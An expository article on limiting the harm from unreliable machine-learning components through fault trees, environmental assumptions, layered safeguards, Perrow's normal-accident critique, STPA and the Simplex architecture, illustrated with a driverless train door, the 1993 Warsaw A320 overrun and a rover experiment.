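# Limits of software safeguards for unreliable machine-learning components and human behaviour

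## How safeguards are added around a component that can be wrong

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Driverless trains, cars and medical devices contain such components, and all of them sometimes give wrong answers. Engineers who build one into a machine that could hurt people therefore add safeguards, such as a second sensor, ordinary software that checks the output, a speed limit, or a person with a stop button. Much of the engineering literature calls these mitigations. The methods for choosing them come from safety engineering, which developed for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical equipment well before engineers used trained models to control machines.

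Some safeguards fail on the same inputs as the model they are meant to check. All of them depend on assumptions about the physical world and about people that software cannot fully check. Engineers disagree about how to respond. Some add layers so that several things must fail at once before harm occurs. Others keep anything that safety depends on outside the learned component. A third group would rather put the effort into a better model and judge it by its record.

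### A door, a camera and an override

"Planning for Mistakes", a chapter in the textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025), uses the doors of a driverless light railway, like the one in London's Docklands, as an example. A camera covers the doorway, and a vision model classifies whether anyone is in it. If the model misses a passenger, a pressure sensor in the door should still keep it from closing on them. A human operator can also disable the safety systems with a manual override.

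The override is there largely to keep trains on time. The model can miss a person or report one where there is none, and a false report holds the train in the station until an operator overrules it. But the override is also one of the three things that determine whether the door closes on a passenger.

### Why engineers count the model as unreliable

An ordinary software component has a specification, a statement of which outputs should follow from which inputs. Programmers can test the code against it and sometimes, with considerable effort, prove that the code meets it. Nobody can write a full specification for recognizing a person in a picture, which is largely why developers train a model to do it. Kästner points out in another chapter, *Safety*, that for some predictions people cannot even settle what a correct answer would be.

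Model errors also lack the independence that engineers rely on elsewhere. Whether one steel axle breaks is largely independent of whether the next one does, so an engineer can multiply their small probabilities of failure to estimate, with some confidence, the chance that both break. A trained model is mostly deterministic, so it usually repeats a mistake when given the same picture again, and a second copy of the model makes the same mistake. Separate models trained on the same data also tend to fail on similar inputs, because they rely on the same accidental correlations. Many errors occur on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. For example, a model whose training pictures showed only adults near the track may miss a child.

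A high average accuracy can hide consistent failures. In an example from *Planning for Mistakes*, an obstacle detector is right 99.99 percent of the time but consistently fails on wheelchair users, which is possible if they appear in very few of the test pictures. A person who wants the model to fail can also cause errors far more often than chance would. For example, a sticker on the platform that the model always classifies as an obstacle is enough to hold the train.

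Kästner's working rule is blunt. Assume that any single prediction may be wrong, and do not count on today's error rate holding tomorrow.

Safety is a property of the whole system, so a safe system can contain unreliable parts. *Safety* borrows an illustration from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A tank with thinner walls and a relief valve is less reliable but safer. Making the vision model more accurate is like thickening the walls, because mistakes become rarer but each one still causes harm unless another part of the system intervenes.

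### Working back from the accident

In this vocabulary, an accident is an unplanned event that causes harm, and a hazard is a state of the system in which an accident can happen. For the train, the hazard is a door closing on a passenger with nothing left to stop it. An accident cannot happen without a hazard, but a hazard does not always lead to an accident, since the passenger may still jump clear.

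A fault tree is a diagram that works back from the harmful event to the combinations of failures that could produce it. The analyst writes the event at the top, asks what would have to happen for it to occur, and repeats the question for each answer. Where several things must happen together, an "and" gate joins them. Where any one of them is enough, the analyst draws an "or" gate. For the train door the result looks like this:

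- The door traps a passenger. Either of these is enough:
  - Both automatic checks fail, which takes both of the following:
    - The vision system misses the person, because the model's prediction is wrong, or the camera is defective, or the light near the door is poor.
    - The pressure sensor does not stop the door, because the sensor malfunctions or the software that reads it crashes.
  - An operator disables the safety systems with the manual override.

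The items at the ends of the branches are basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. Where to stop is a matter of judgement, since one could go on to ask why the light is poor or what leads an operator to use the override wrongly. For the model, *Planning for Mistakes* recommends treating "the prediction is wrong" as a basic event, because people can speculate about why a model got a picture wrong but can rarely pin down the cause.

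A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together are enough to cause the harmful event, but would not be enough if any one were removed. The train door has seven, and each includes a person in the doorway. Six of them also require two failures at the same moment, combining one of three ways the vision system can fail with one of two ways the pressure sensor can fail. The seventh requires only one failure, the override.

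Once the cut sets are written down, an engineer can address them in two ways. The first is to remove a cause. Currently, a crash of the software that reads the pressure sensor can let the door close. If the door instead stays open whenever that software stops responding, the crash no longer belongs in the fault tree, which eliminates three of the seven cut sets. However, a crash then delays a train.

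The other is to require one more failure before the hazard can occur. If the engineer fits a second pressure sensor, both sensors must malfunction before the door can close on someone the vision system has missed. No cut set disappears, but three of them get longer. This kind of redesign is more common in practice, and most mitigations in *Safety* work this way, by increasing the number of independent conditions that must hold before the system enters a hazardous state. Two sensors that feed the same crash-prone program are not fully independent, because they fail together when the program does. The second sensor is therefore worth much less if nobody has fixed the default first.

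### What a second sensor buys

Some numbers help here. They are purely illustrative and describe no real railway. Suppose that there is a person in the door. The vision model misses that person 1 time in 100, the pressure sensor fails 1 time in 1,000, and an operator wrongly uses the override 1 time in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that the door traps the person is very nearly

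(1/100 × 1/1,000) + 1/10,000 = 0.00001 + 0.0001 = 0.00011,

or 1.1 in 10,000. The table compares what different improvements would do to that figure. The row on software crashes needs one further invented assumption, that crashes make up half of the sensor's failures.

| Change | Both automatic checks fail (per 10,000) | Wrong override (per 10,000) | Total (per 10,000) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
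| None | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | |
| Door stays open if the sensor software crashes | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 5% |
| Model makes a tenth as many misses | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 8% |
| Second independent pressure sensor | 0.0001 | 1 | 1.0001 | 9% |
| Half as many wrong overrides | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 45% |

The second sensor makes a joint failure of the automatic checks a thousand times rarer, but it lowers the passenger's risk by only about 9 percent. A model that never missed anyone would do no better. The risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place is called the residual risk. Here nearly all of it comes from the operator, and better cameras or sensors cannot reduce that part.

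The average can hide a much higher risk for some passengers. Suppose all of the model's misses fall on the one passenger in a hundred who uses a wheelchair. The overall miss rate is still 1 in 100 and the total risk is still 1.1 in 10,000. But the model doesn't protect the wheelchair user at all, so that passenger's risk is 1/1,000 + 1/10,000, or 11 in 10,000, while everybody else's is 1 in 10,000. The second sensor, which looked nearly pointless on the average figures, cuts the wheelchair user's risk by 91 percent, to about 1 in 10,000, and leaves everybody else's unchanged.

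This arithmetic requires an error rate for the model, but Kästner calls it "a dangerous path" to reason about model mistakes as if they were random. It also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which has to be supported by evidence about those particular safeguards. *Planning for Mistakes* says that fault trees are never really complete, so the residual risk that an engineer computes from one leaves out any failures the analysts missed. The calculation is still useful for showing which branch contributes most to the risk, but the total is too uncertain to quote to two decimal places.

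### What the software has to take on trust

Two of the basic events in the tree, poor light near the door and a careless override, result from false assumptions rather than from the failure of a part, such as a broken camera. Somebody assumed that the light would be good enough and that operators would take care.

The standard way of handling such things in software engineering comes from Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, starts from the observation that the customer for a system wants something to be true in the world, and the computer touches the world only at a few points. A requirement (R) is therefore a condition on the world: the door does not close on a passenger. A specification (S) is a condition on what happens at the boundary between the computer and its surroundings: when these signals arrive, send that command. Between the two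 stand the environment assertions (E), which describe how the world behaves whatever the software does. They are also known as environmental assumptions. The three should fit together as

E, S ⊢ R,

which reads: from E and S together, R follows. Jackson insists that it must follow with no further knowledge of the environment. Anything that the argument needs and that nobody wrote into E is a gap.

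In his example, a lift has a sensor at each floor that is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and a quarter of an inch above it. A rising car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. Software that switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on therefore stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough, even though the software never receives the car's position. If wear in the machinery increases the coasting distance to 12 inches, the program still does exactly what the specification requires, but the car stops nearly 4 inches too high.

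The same gap can mislead people as well as programs. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an indicator on the control panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator was wired to the electromagnet that worked the valve, and showed only whether current was flowing there. Jackson counts this among the contributory causes of the accident.

Assumptions about people are even harder to guarantee. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde discusses an electronic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to set off. The software can't detect what the driver wants, so it releases the brake when the engine speeds up. That works if the engine speeds up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator, and the driver presses it exactly when he or she wants to go. On a hot day, the air conditioning can speed up the engine by itself and release the brake when the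 driver doesn't want to go. An engineer who spots this can change the design. But the link between the pedal and the driver's intention is what van Lamsweerde calls an expectation, a rule for people's behaviour that the machine cannot enforce, so the most anyone can do is write a procedure and hope that people follow it.

Jackson points out that E has to describe the environment as it will be once the system is running, and that a new system can change people's habits and skills in ways that are very hard to predict. In the train example, the designers assumed a careful operator, but that operator may become less careful after a year of false alarms.

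A learned component also causes a problem with S. The argument from E and S to R requires a complete S, and none exists for "there is a person in this picture". The engineer has only a model that performed well on some test pictures and an assumption that pictures from the doorway will resemble them.

### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment, killing one crew member and one passenger. The aircraft's braking system contained no machine learning. Software engineers have used the case in teaching ever since because the program worked as specified and the aircraft still did not stop in time.

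The requirement was sound. An aircraft should not deploy its ground braking devices while it is flying. But "flying" is a fact about the world, and the computers had only sensor readings. The designers settled on these conditions:

- The ground spoilers, panels on the wing that destroy its lift, would extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were under compression (which takes at least 6.3 tonnes on each), or if the wheels on both gears were turning faster than the equivalent of 72 knots.
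- Reverse thrust would engage only if the shock absorbers on both sides were under compression. Wheel speed did not enter into it.
- The wheel brakes, in their normal mode, would work once the wheels on both sides had spun up to 80 percent of a computed reference speed.

The crew had added speed as a precaution against sudden changes of wind, and the tailwind was well over the aircraft's 10-knot limit. They landed with the right wing low to counter a crosswind. The right-hand gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the pilots took that for a full touchdown. The left-hand gear registered nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then, the spoilers stayed down and reverse thrust was locked out, and the crew could not override the lock.

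*Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) reconstructs the landing numerically and shows that the two alternative conditions for the spoilers were less of a backup than they look, because the same light load on the wheels defeated both signals. At 149 knots, about the speed at which the nose wheel came down, the wings still carried so much of the aircraft's weight that only about 9 tonnes rested on the runway. That was too little to compress both shock absorbers, and it was ideal for aquaplaning, in which a tyre rides up on a film of water and does not spin up as it should.

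Most people learn about this accident in a simplified form. In the course slides *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, by Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheel sensors detect pulses, and the false assumption is that an aircraft is moving on the runway exactly when its wheels are turning. Van Lamsweerde gives the same assumption. Kästner's chapter *Gathering Requirements* includes both the load and the wheel speed but applies the either/or rule to reverse thrust, when it belonged to the spoilers. Leyman words the trigger differently again. Any of these versions can be used to teach the difference between the world and the machine, but they change the explanation of the accident. In the slides' version, aquaplaning alone kept reverse thrust locked, and a dry runway would have freed it at once. Under the actual logic, reverse thrust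 would have stayed locked even on a dry runway until the left shock absorber was compressed.

In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin found ambiguous conditions and loose terms in the pilots' manual's description of the braking system. The manual describes the spoilers as extending at "touch down" of the main landing gear, as if the computers had direct access to that event. Ladkin suggested putting the word "sensed" before the name of every such variable, which would have kept clear the distinction between actual and sensed touchdown that mattered at Warsaw.

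The official inquiry attributed the crash to the crew's decisions and actions rather than to a bad assumption in the software. It added that the design of the braking system and gaps in the operating manual had affected what the crew did. Leyman's model can compare the effects of such factors. It relies on some aerodynamic values that he estimated from experience, but it reproduces almost exactly the distance at which the aircraft slowed to 70 knots. About 2,830 metres were available. Leyman calculated that the aircraft would have stopped in 2,745 metres if the braking devices had needed only one main gear and the nose gear on the ground, in about 2,350 metres without aquaplaning, and in 2,225 metres if airspeed and tailwind had been within the airline's own limits. Any one of these changes would have been enough to stop the aircraft in the distance available. In a fault tree, the three conditions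 belong to the same minimal cut set, which is why Leyman thought it unprofitable to single one out as the cause.

Ordinary testing, which compares a program with its specification, would not have found the problem. *Gathering Requirements* notes that software engineers put most of their effort into that comparison, which many tools support, while wrong assumptions seem to be the more pressing source of trouble in almost every discussion of safety.

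### Two reasons why safeguards fall short

In *Planning for Mistakes*, Kästner explains how to lengthen cut sets and remove basic events, but cautions that "our mitigations will rarely be perfect". He says this is because the learned components stay unreliable and it is hard to reason about the real world and human behaviour from within software.

The first reason matters most when the safeguard is itself a trained model, such as one that filters another model's output. It should matter less as models improve. The second reason would remain even if the model were perfect. The computers at Warsaw had no machine-learning components, and the override on the train door would be just as dangerous if the camera never missed anyone. In the invented figures above, the model and the sensor account for about a tenth of the remaining risk and the operator for the rest. Only evidence about a real system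 can show how its risk is divided, and that division determines where another safeguard would help.

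## The case for layers of safeguards, and the objection that each layer adds hazards

Engineers who favour layers assume that the model will be wrong, and try to design the rest of the system so that a wrong answer does no harm. Kästner holds this system-safety view, as do his Carnegie Mellon University colleagues Yining Hong and Christopher Timperley, and many people who write safety standards for vehicles and industrial machinery.

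The case for layers of safeguards starts from the expectation that errors will persist. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, states that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect". Some errors occur because the image itself is ambiguous, as when a distant object is in fog. The rest come from training, which favours common cases over rare ones and picks up accidental cues. One system for telling bears from dogs, for example, relied on snow in the background. If errors are permanent, somebody has to decide what the machine does when one occurs. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, for instance, should slow down and move closer, which takes a little time but gives its cameras a better view.

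An engineer setting a target error rate then weighs the cost of more training data against the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design. A cheap pressure sensor may improve safety more than another million labelled pictures.

Safety-critical systems routinely use extra safeguards to make up for weak components. In the same report, the National Academies warn that these safeguards may not fully make up for a model that degrades or fails to recognize what is in front of it. Methods for evaluating a whole system in use are also even less developed than methods for evaluating a model by itself. There is agreement that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards and that building them into machines safely will take a new engineering discipline, but how far layers of safeguards can close the gap is still in dispute.

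### Reliability and safety

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a part does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is a property of the whole system. In Leveson's example, a gas tank with thin walls and a relief valve is safer than one with thick walls alone.

A system can also fail when all its parts are reliable. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When the probe's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a spurious signal. The programmers had been led to believe that this signal meant the probe had landed, so the software shut down the engines and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the program both worked as intended. The error was the opposite of the one at Warsaw, where the Airbus computers failed to detect a real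 touchdown.

Every safeguard depends on conditions of its own. For the relief valve to work, it must open at the right pressure, someone must keep it from rusting shut, and the gas must escape to a place with no flame.

### What each kind of safeguard needs

*Planning for Mistakes* catalogues safeguards for learned components. The table lists the main kinds, the errors each one stops, and the assumption it depends on.

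| Safeguard | Example | What it stops | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output limits, often called guardrails | A list of banned words filters the replies that an email program suggests | Outputs that break a rule someone wrote in advance | The harmful output breaks one of those rules |
| Undo | A user resets a thermostat, or a blocked seller appeals to a person | Lasting harm from a wrong action | Somebody notices in time, and the harm is reversible |
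| A checker over a doer | A gyroscope senses that a train is leaning too far in a curve, and a controller brakes | Bad commands whose effects show before the harm does | The checker can detect the mistake, with time left to act |
| Reduced operation | A train whose laser sensor fails runs on cameras, slower and with longer gaps | Harm from carrying on at full speed with a known fault | The system notices the fault, and the reduced mode is safe |
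| Redundancy | A second camera takes over when one breaks | The loss of a single part | The parts do not fail under the same conditions |
| Containment | Separate computers run the train and its advertising screens | Faults that spread from a minor part to a critical one | Engineers have found every path between the parts |
| Human review | An operator confirms an obstacle alert before the train leaves | Mistakes that a person can recognize | The person is attentive and has the knowledge and time to judge |

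A checker tests something easier than whether the model's answer is right, because software that could reliably spot the model's wrong answers could usually replace the model. The controller on the leaning train measures the lean, which is what would derail the train, rather than judging whether the model chose the right acceleration. It measures the lean with an instrument that the model does not use.

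Containment needs more care with a learned component than with ordinary software. On a US Navy ship, a data entry once caused a division by zero, the error spread to a central control component, and the ship needed a three-hour reboot. Isolating programs from each other is a good way to stop that sort of crash. But a model that misreads a picture usually passes on a wrong answer in the correct format without crashing anything, and the next component accepts it.

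Reduced operation requires a safe state to retreat to, such as a train coming to a stop. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2003) compares how different industries approach safety and points out that a nuclear plant can shut down, but an aircraft in flight often has no equivalent safe state.

Some guardrails need no detection. Driverless trains usually run on fenced-off track, and many stations have platform doors that open only when a train is there. Both keep people off the rails regardless of what the model detects. The fence, for example, still works when fog blocks a camera's view. The best reason for combining different kinds of safeguards is that conditions that defeat one may not affect another.

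### Turning the analysis on the safeguards

Someone still has to find the assumptions. One method for this within the layered view is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's work. It treats an accident as a failure of control and studies the loops between controllers and whatever they control. A controller can be a program, a supervisor, a training course or a regulator.

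Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, tried a modified version on a deliberately harmless example, an assistant inside ChatGPT that recommends hiking trails. They generated the long lists with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and edited them by hand.

In Step 1, the analyst works out what could go wrong and for whom. The team listed 20 stakeholders, including local businesses and the organizations that manage the trails, and identified 145 possible losses based on what the stakeholders value. They then found 1,159 hazards, meaning system states that could lead to these losses, and merged them into 50. They had not expected some of these, such as a recommendation that sends people to an ecologically sensitive area or onto a trail in dangerous conditions. The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint that the system must satisfy.

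Step 2 maps the controllers that enforce the constraints. The existing assistant had hardly any, so the team designed new ones. The language model suggested 10 to 15 possibilities per hazard, and the team pursued three hazards: poor personalization, no way for users to withdraw consent, and no monitoring of the system's performance. To address the lack of monitoring, they added a dashboard for an operator to watch.

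Step 3 is to identify how a controller's action could be unsafe. It could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too prolonged, or cut short. Step 4 is to work out why that might happen. The team applied both steps to the data scientists who update the language model. They might upgrade too early because they trust a new version without checking how it works with the trail database, or too late because they have more data than they can sort through.

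The team also learned from this exercise that their monitoring plan was "naive". It did not ensure that the operator would look at the dashboard regularly, spot a problem, or keep looking after a long run of pointless notifications. They added automatic alerts, a process for finding and eliminating false ones, and a named person to check in with the operator every month.

The same questions would help with the train door. In the fault tree, "an operator disables the safety systems" is a single event. An analyst using STPA would ask whether the operator might leave the override on after the original fault has cleared, and what in the control room would make that likely.

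The trail example is weak evidence. It is a demonstration by people who advocate the method, with no comparison group and no follow-up to see which hazards occurred. The team designed safeguards for three of the 50 hazards and left out the one that might get a hiker killed. Hong and colleagues admit that the analysis quickly becomes unmanageable. It also has no natural stopping point, because the monthly check-in is itself a controller and can lapse just as the monitoring of the dashboard can.

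### Perrow's objection

That regress is harmless if each round leaves less risk than the one before. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems the risk does not shrink this way. His theory, which he developed after the accident at Three Mile Island, rests on two properties of those systems.

A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see or understand. It has tight coupling when a change in one part quickly alters the state of others. In a system with both properties, small failures that would be harmless separately can combine and spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called the result a normal accident because it comes from the way the system is built.

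A safeguard is another part with its own ways of failing and its own connections, so adding one makes the system more complex. It may also encourage people to take more risks. Perrow concluded that added devices cannot remove such accidents and may create new kinds, and that people should not build systems of this type where an accident would be catastrophic.

He could point to the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Part of the core melted, and the reactor never recovered. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped bring about the meltdown. The space shuttle *Challenger* shows how extra safeguards can affect people's judgement. According to Dulac and colleagues, the managers who approved its launch in cold weather relied partly on a second rubber seal, a backup for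 the first, but both seals failed.

A small calculation shows when a layer does more harm than good. Suppose accidents happen with probability r, and a new safeguard prevents a fraction e of them but causes accidents of its own with probability a. The new total is

(1 − e) × r + a,

which is an improvement only if a is smaller than e × r. Each successful layer makes r smaller, so the next one has less to prevent. Nothing makes a shrink at the same rate.

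The invented figures for the train door come close to this limit. The second pressure sensor lowered the average risk from 1.1 to about 1.0 in 10,000. If it also produces false alarms that lead operators to misuse the override a tenth more often, the average goes back up to 1.1. That unchanged average can combine a large gain for a few people with a small loss for the rest. If all of the vision model's misses fall on wheelchair users, their risk still drops from 11 in 10,000 to about 1.1, while everybody else's rises from 1 to 1.1.

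San Francisco had a mild example on 20 December 2025, when a power failure put out traffic signals across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask for remote confirmation before proceeding. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in requests, which created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stopped taxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free them in a particular order. Each check made sense for the individual car, but the cars shared a queue and a road network, so one car's check could delay others.

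### Parts that pass their tests

A more recent version of the objection targets how AI developers use safeguards. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to a common score for model performance, argues that safe components do not add up to a safe system. Verification can show that a component meets its specification under stated assumptions, but not how it will interact with other components, even when those assumptions hold. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The airliner differed in important ways that pilots did not hear about, and fatal crashes followed.

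Kroll and colleagues see the same mistake when developers delegate safety to a filter or a guard model, a second model that screens the first one's output. Protective software can also cause harm itself. In 2024, a badly formatted update to a security tool stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf (2023) objects to borrowing methods of analysis that engineers developed for hardware. Her main target is Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each component can fail and traces the consequences forward, but she makes the same objection to fault trees. Hardware failures are largely random, so engineers can measure how often they happen, whereas software failures are systematic, meaning that they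 have a definite cause and recur until somebody changes the design. An analysis built on random component failures therefore gives the wrong kind of number for software, and it overlooks accidents in which no component fails.

The objection is strongest when the safeguard is itself a learned component. Standards such as IEC 61508 require a protective function to meet a safety integrity level, which limits how often it may fail when needed. Hardware engineers use measured failure rates to support the claim that a function meets this target, while programmers use increasingly strict development methods, such as formal verification and exhaustive testing. Many of those methods do not carry over to a trained model, because its design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Engineers can include a trained checker in a fault tree, but they have no established way to justify the failure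 probability they assign to it.

Kästner, by contrast, calls FMEA a natural fit for systems with learned components. He and Khlaaf disagree less than this suggests, because he uses the method to make people list what could go wrong, and he also warns against treating a model's mistakes as random. The list can still be useful even if Khlaaf is right about the probabilities. Her own alternative scores each hazard by its probability and severity within an operational design domain (the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work). It has a related weakness, because she leaves the question of how to find the probability to future research.

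### The reply

Supporters of system safety accept much of this. Dulac and colleagues agree with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely. They call his case against redundancy "very compelling", but they object that he considers no other remedy. An engineer can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove functions that nobody needs, or shape two plugs so that a technician cannot connect the wrong wires. These changes make a system simpler. Protection also doesn't always require engineers to foresee the cause of an accident, since a ship's lifeboats are useful whatever sinks it.

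Air traffic control is the best example Dulac and colleagues give. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how one sector can affect another, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Another group of researchers had cited air traffic control and aircraft carriers as counterexamples to Perrow's theory, describing both as complex and tightly coupled operations with few accidents. Dulac and colleagues answer that both are safe because they are loosely coupled, and that they therefore support his theory.

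Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy and added protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safe. Leveson wants engineers to remove hazards early, and cites an estimate that 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions affecting safety come in the first phases of a project. By that standard, the fence along the track and the door that stays open when its software crashes are better safeguards than a second sensor, though engineers more often choose the sensor.

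Removing hazards has limits too. Tightly coupled designs exist because they do more or run more efficiently, so loosening them sacrifices some of that capability or efficiency. Developers also often use machine learning in places that nobody can simplify. A city cannot fence pedestrians off from every driverless car the way a railway can fence its track, so the hazard stays and the remaining options are mostly slowing down, checking and adding backups.

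### What each side predicts

The layered view predicts that accidents become rarer as engineers add safeguards that fail for different reasons, and that most of the remaining accidents come from conditions a careful analysis could have listed. Perrow's theory predicts the same for simple or loosely coupled systems. For complex and tightly coupled systems, it predicts that adding safeguards eventually stops reducing accidents, that surprising combinations of failures cause the accidents that remain, and that safeguards are often among the causes. *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary by AHRQ, the US agency for health-care research, makes the stronger claim that a major accident becomes more probable over time whatever people do to prevent it.

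Case histories cannot settle whether safeguards cause more accidents than they prevent. The Fermi reactor shows that a safety device can cause an accident, but investigators do not write reports on accidents that a device prevented, so a collection of disasters cannot show the net effect. A fair test would compare accident rates before and after similar safeguards were added to tightly and loosely coupled systems. The San Francisco backlog fits either account. Perrow would expect a check to back up when every car needs it at once. An analyst using STPA would say that "mistimed" is on the checklist, so someone should have asked what happens when the confirmation comes late. Waymo later promised a software change for power failures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), but something other than a power failure may cause the next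 surge in requests.

Some researchers combine the two theories. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites Perrow on how minor failures interact and recommends STPA for such cases.

Kroll and colleagues draw on Perrow but reject a premise that the strong form of his theory needs, that the great industrial disasters came from interactions nobody could have foreseen. In their reading, people inside the organizations usually knew of the hazard, but schedules, incentives or a dislike of bad news kept anyone from acting on it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how this can happen when people break a safety rule, no disaster follows, and the breach comes to seem normal. Layers can speed this up, because a lapse in one usually does no visible harm while the others hold. If most accidents come from known hazards that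 nobody acted on, a longer list of hazards will prevent few of them unless somebody on the project has the authority to act on it.

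## The case for keeping safety outside the learned component

Some engineers will let a learned component steer a car or fly a drone, as long as the last safeguard is not itself learned and can still prevent an accident when the learned component is wrong. This matters more to them than how many safeguards the system has.

The case for keeping safety outside the learned component builds on Khlaaf's point that engineers have no established way to justify a failure probability for a trained model. If a trained model is the last barrier, the risk of the whole system depends on that unknown probability. With a pressure sensor or a short piece of ordinary code as the last barrier, engineers can measure how often it fails or prove what it does.

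Keeping safety outside the learned component is feasible because preventing an accident is often easier than doing the task well. Driving across a city takes a great deal of understanding, but stopping before a collision takes little more than a distance, a speed and working brakes. The barrier that stops the car can therefore be simple enough to check thoroughly, even though the driving software is not.

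A separate barrier also still works when the model changes. Developers retrain models often, and each new version may make new mistakes. A safety argument that assumes nothing about the model still holds after an update, or after an attacker finds a picture that the model always gets wrong.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, the subject of the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes Simplex as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

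Its inventor, the computer scientist Lui Sha, explains it with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose programmers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, while a small verified program prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any item. The small program then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that this would hold even if a person did the fast sorting.

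When software controls a machine, there may be no quick test of whether a steering command is right, so Simplex tests whether the simple controller could still bring the machine back to safety after the command. The simple controller can do this only from certain states, meaning combinations of position, speed and angle. For a simple enough machine, engineers can calculate a region guaranteed to contain only such states. A monitor leaves the complex controller in charge within that region and switches to the simple one before the machine leaves it. The complex controller can therefore make any number of mistakes, as long as the simple one can recover from each.

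The Boeing 777 airliner has two flight controllers. The normal one is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The backup uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within limits the backup could handle.

The complex part can be a person as well as software. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an overview of such designs, says it can be a neural network or a human pilot. Sha's example is a hospital patient who presses a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient's behaviour, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

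Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the design on a small rover that a neural network drove along a 20-metre corridor course. The safe controller used only lidar, which measures distance with laser light. As an obstacle got closer, it limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe controller triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's top speed to 2 metres per second. The rover weaved more and the limits slowed it in the bends, but it finished the course.

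These were a few runs on one course, with dangers the researchers chose. They also show how hard it is to keep the safe side independent of the learned one. The corridor was only two metres wide, so the team kept the side margins small to avoid many needless stops. They considered this acceptable partly because the network could not normally command more than 1 metre per second. But that limit was a property of the component they had decided not to trust, and the simulated attack removed it. The safe side ran on Linux and a large robotics package that sometimes behaved unexpectedly, so it was far from the small verified controller that Sha has in mind.

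The monitor also needs accurate information about the machine's state. Crenshaw worked in a laboratory where a camera tracked model cars that kept colliding. After a redesign based on Simplex, the vision system reported the cars correctly at least 99 percent of the time and stopped any car whose location was in doubt. That check would still miss a car if the system reported the wrong location with high confidence.

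### Barriers and interlocks

Safety engineers generally rank removing a hazard first, then guards and interlocks that physically block it, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. Lower-ranked measures depend more on somebody noticing or remembering something. On a driverless railway, platform doors and track fencing rank high, and the fence works without having to detect anything. A recorded announcement telling passengers to stand clear is a warning, and a rule that operators must check the camera before using the override is a procedure.

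An interlock blocks an action unless some condition holds, as when a microwave oven will not run with its door open. Interlocks are attractive for robots that take instructions in ordinary language, because a filter on the wording may miss the danger. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, give the example of a request to heat a metal bowl, which sounds harmless but may lead a robot to start a fire by putting the bowl in a microwave oven. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety, call the physical layer of sensors and motors the last line of defence against physical harm and want hardware that blocks unsafe commands. They also warn that attackers can make lidar give false readings, and lidar was the only sensor the rover's safe controller had.

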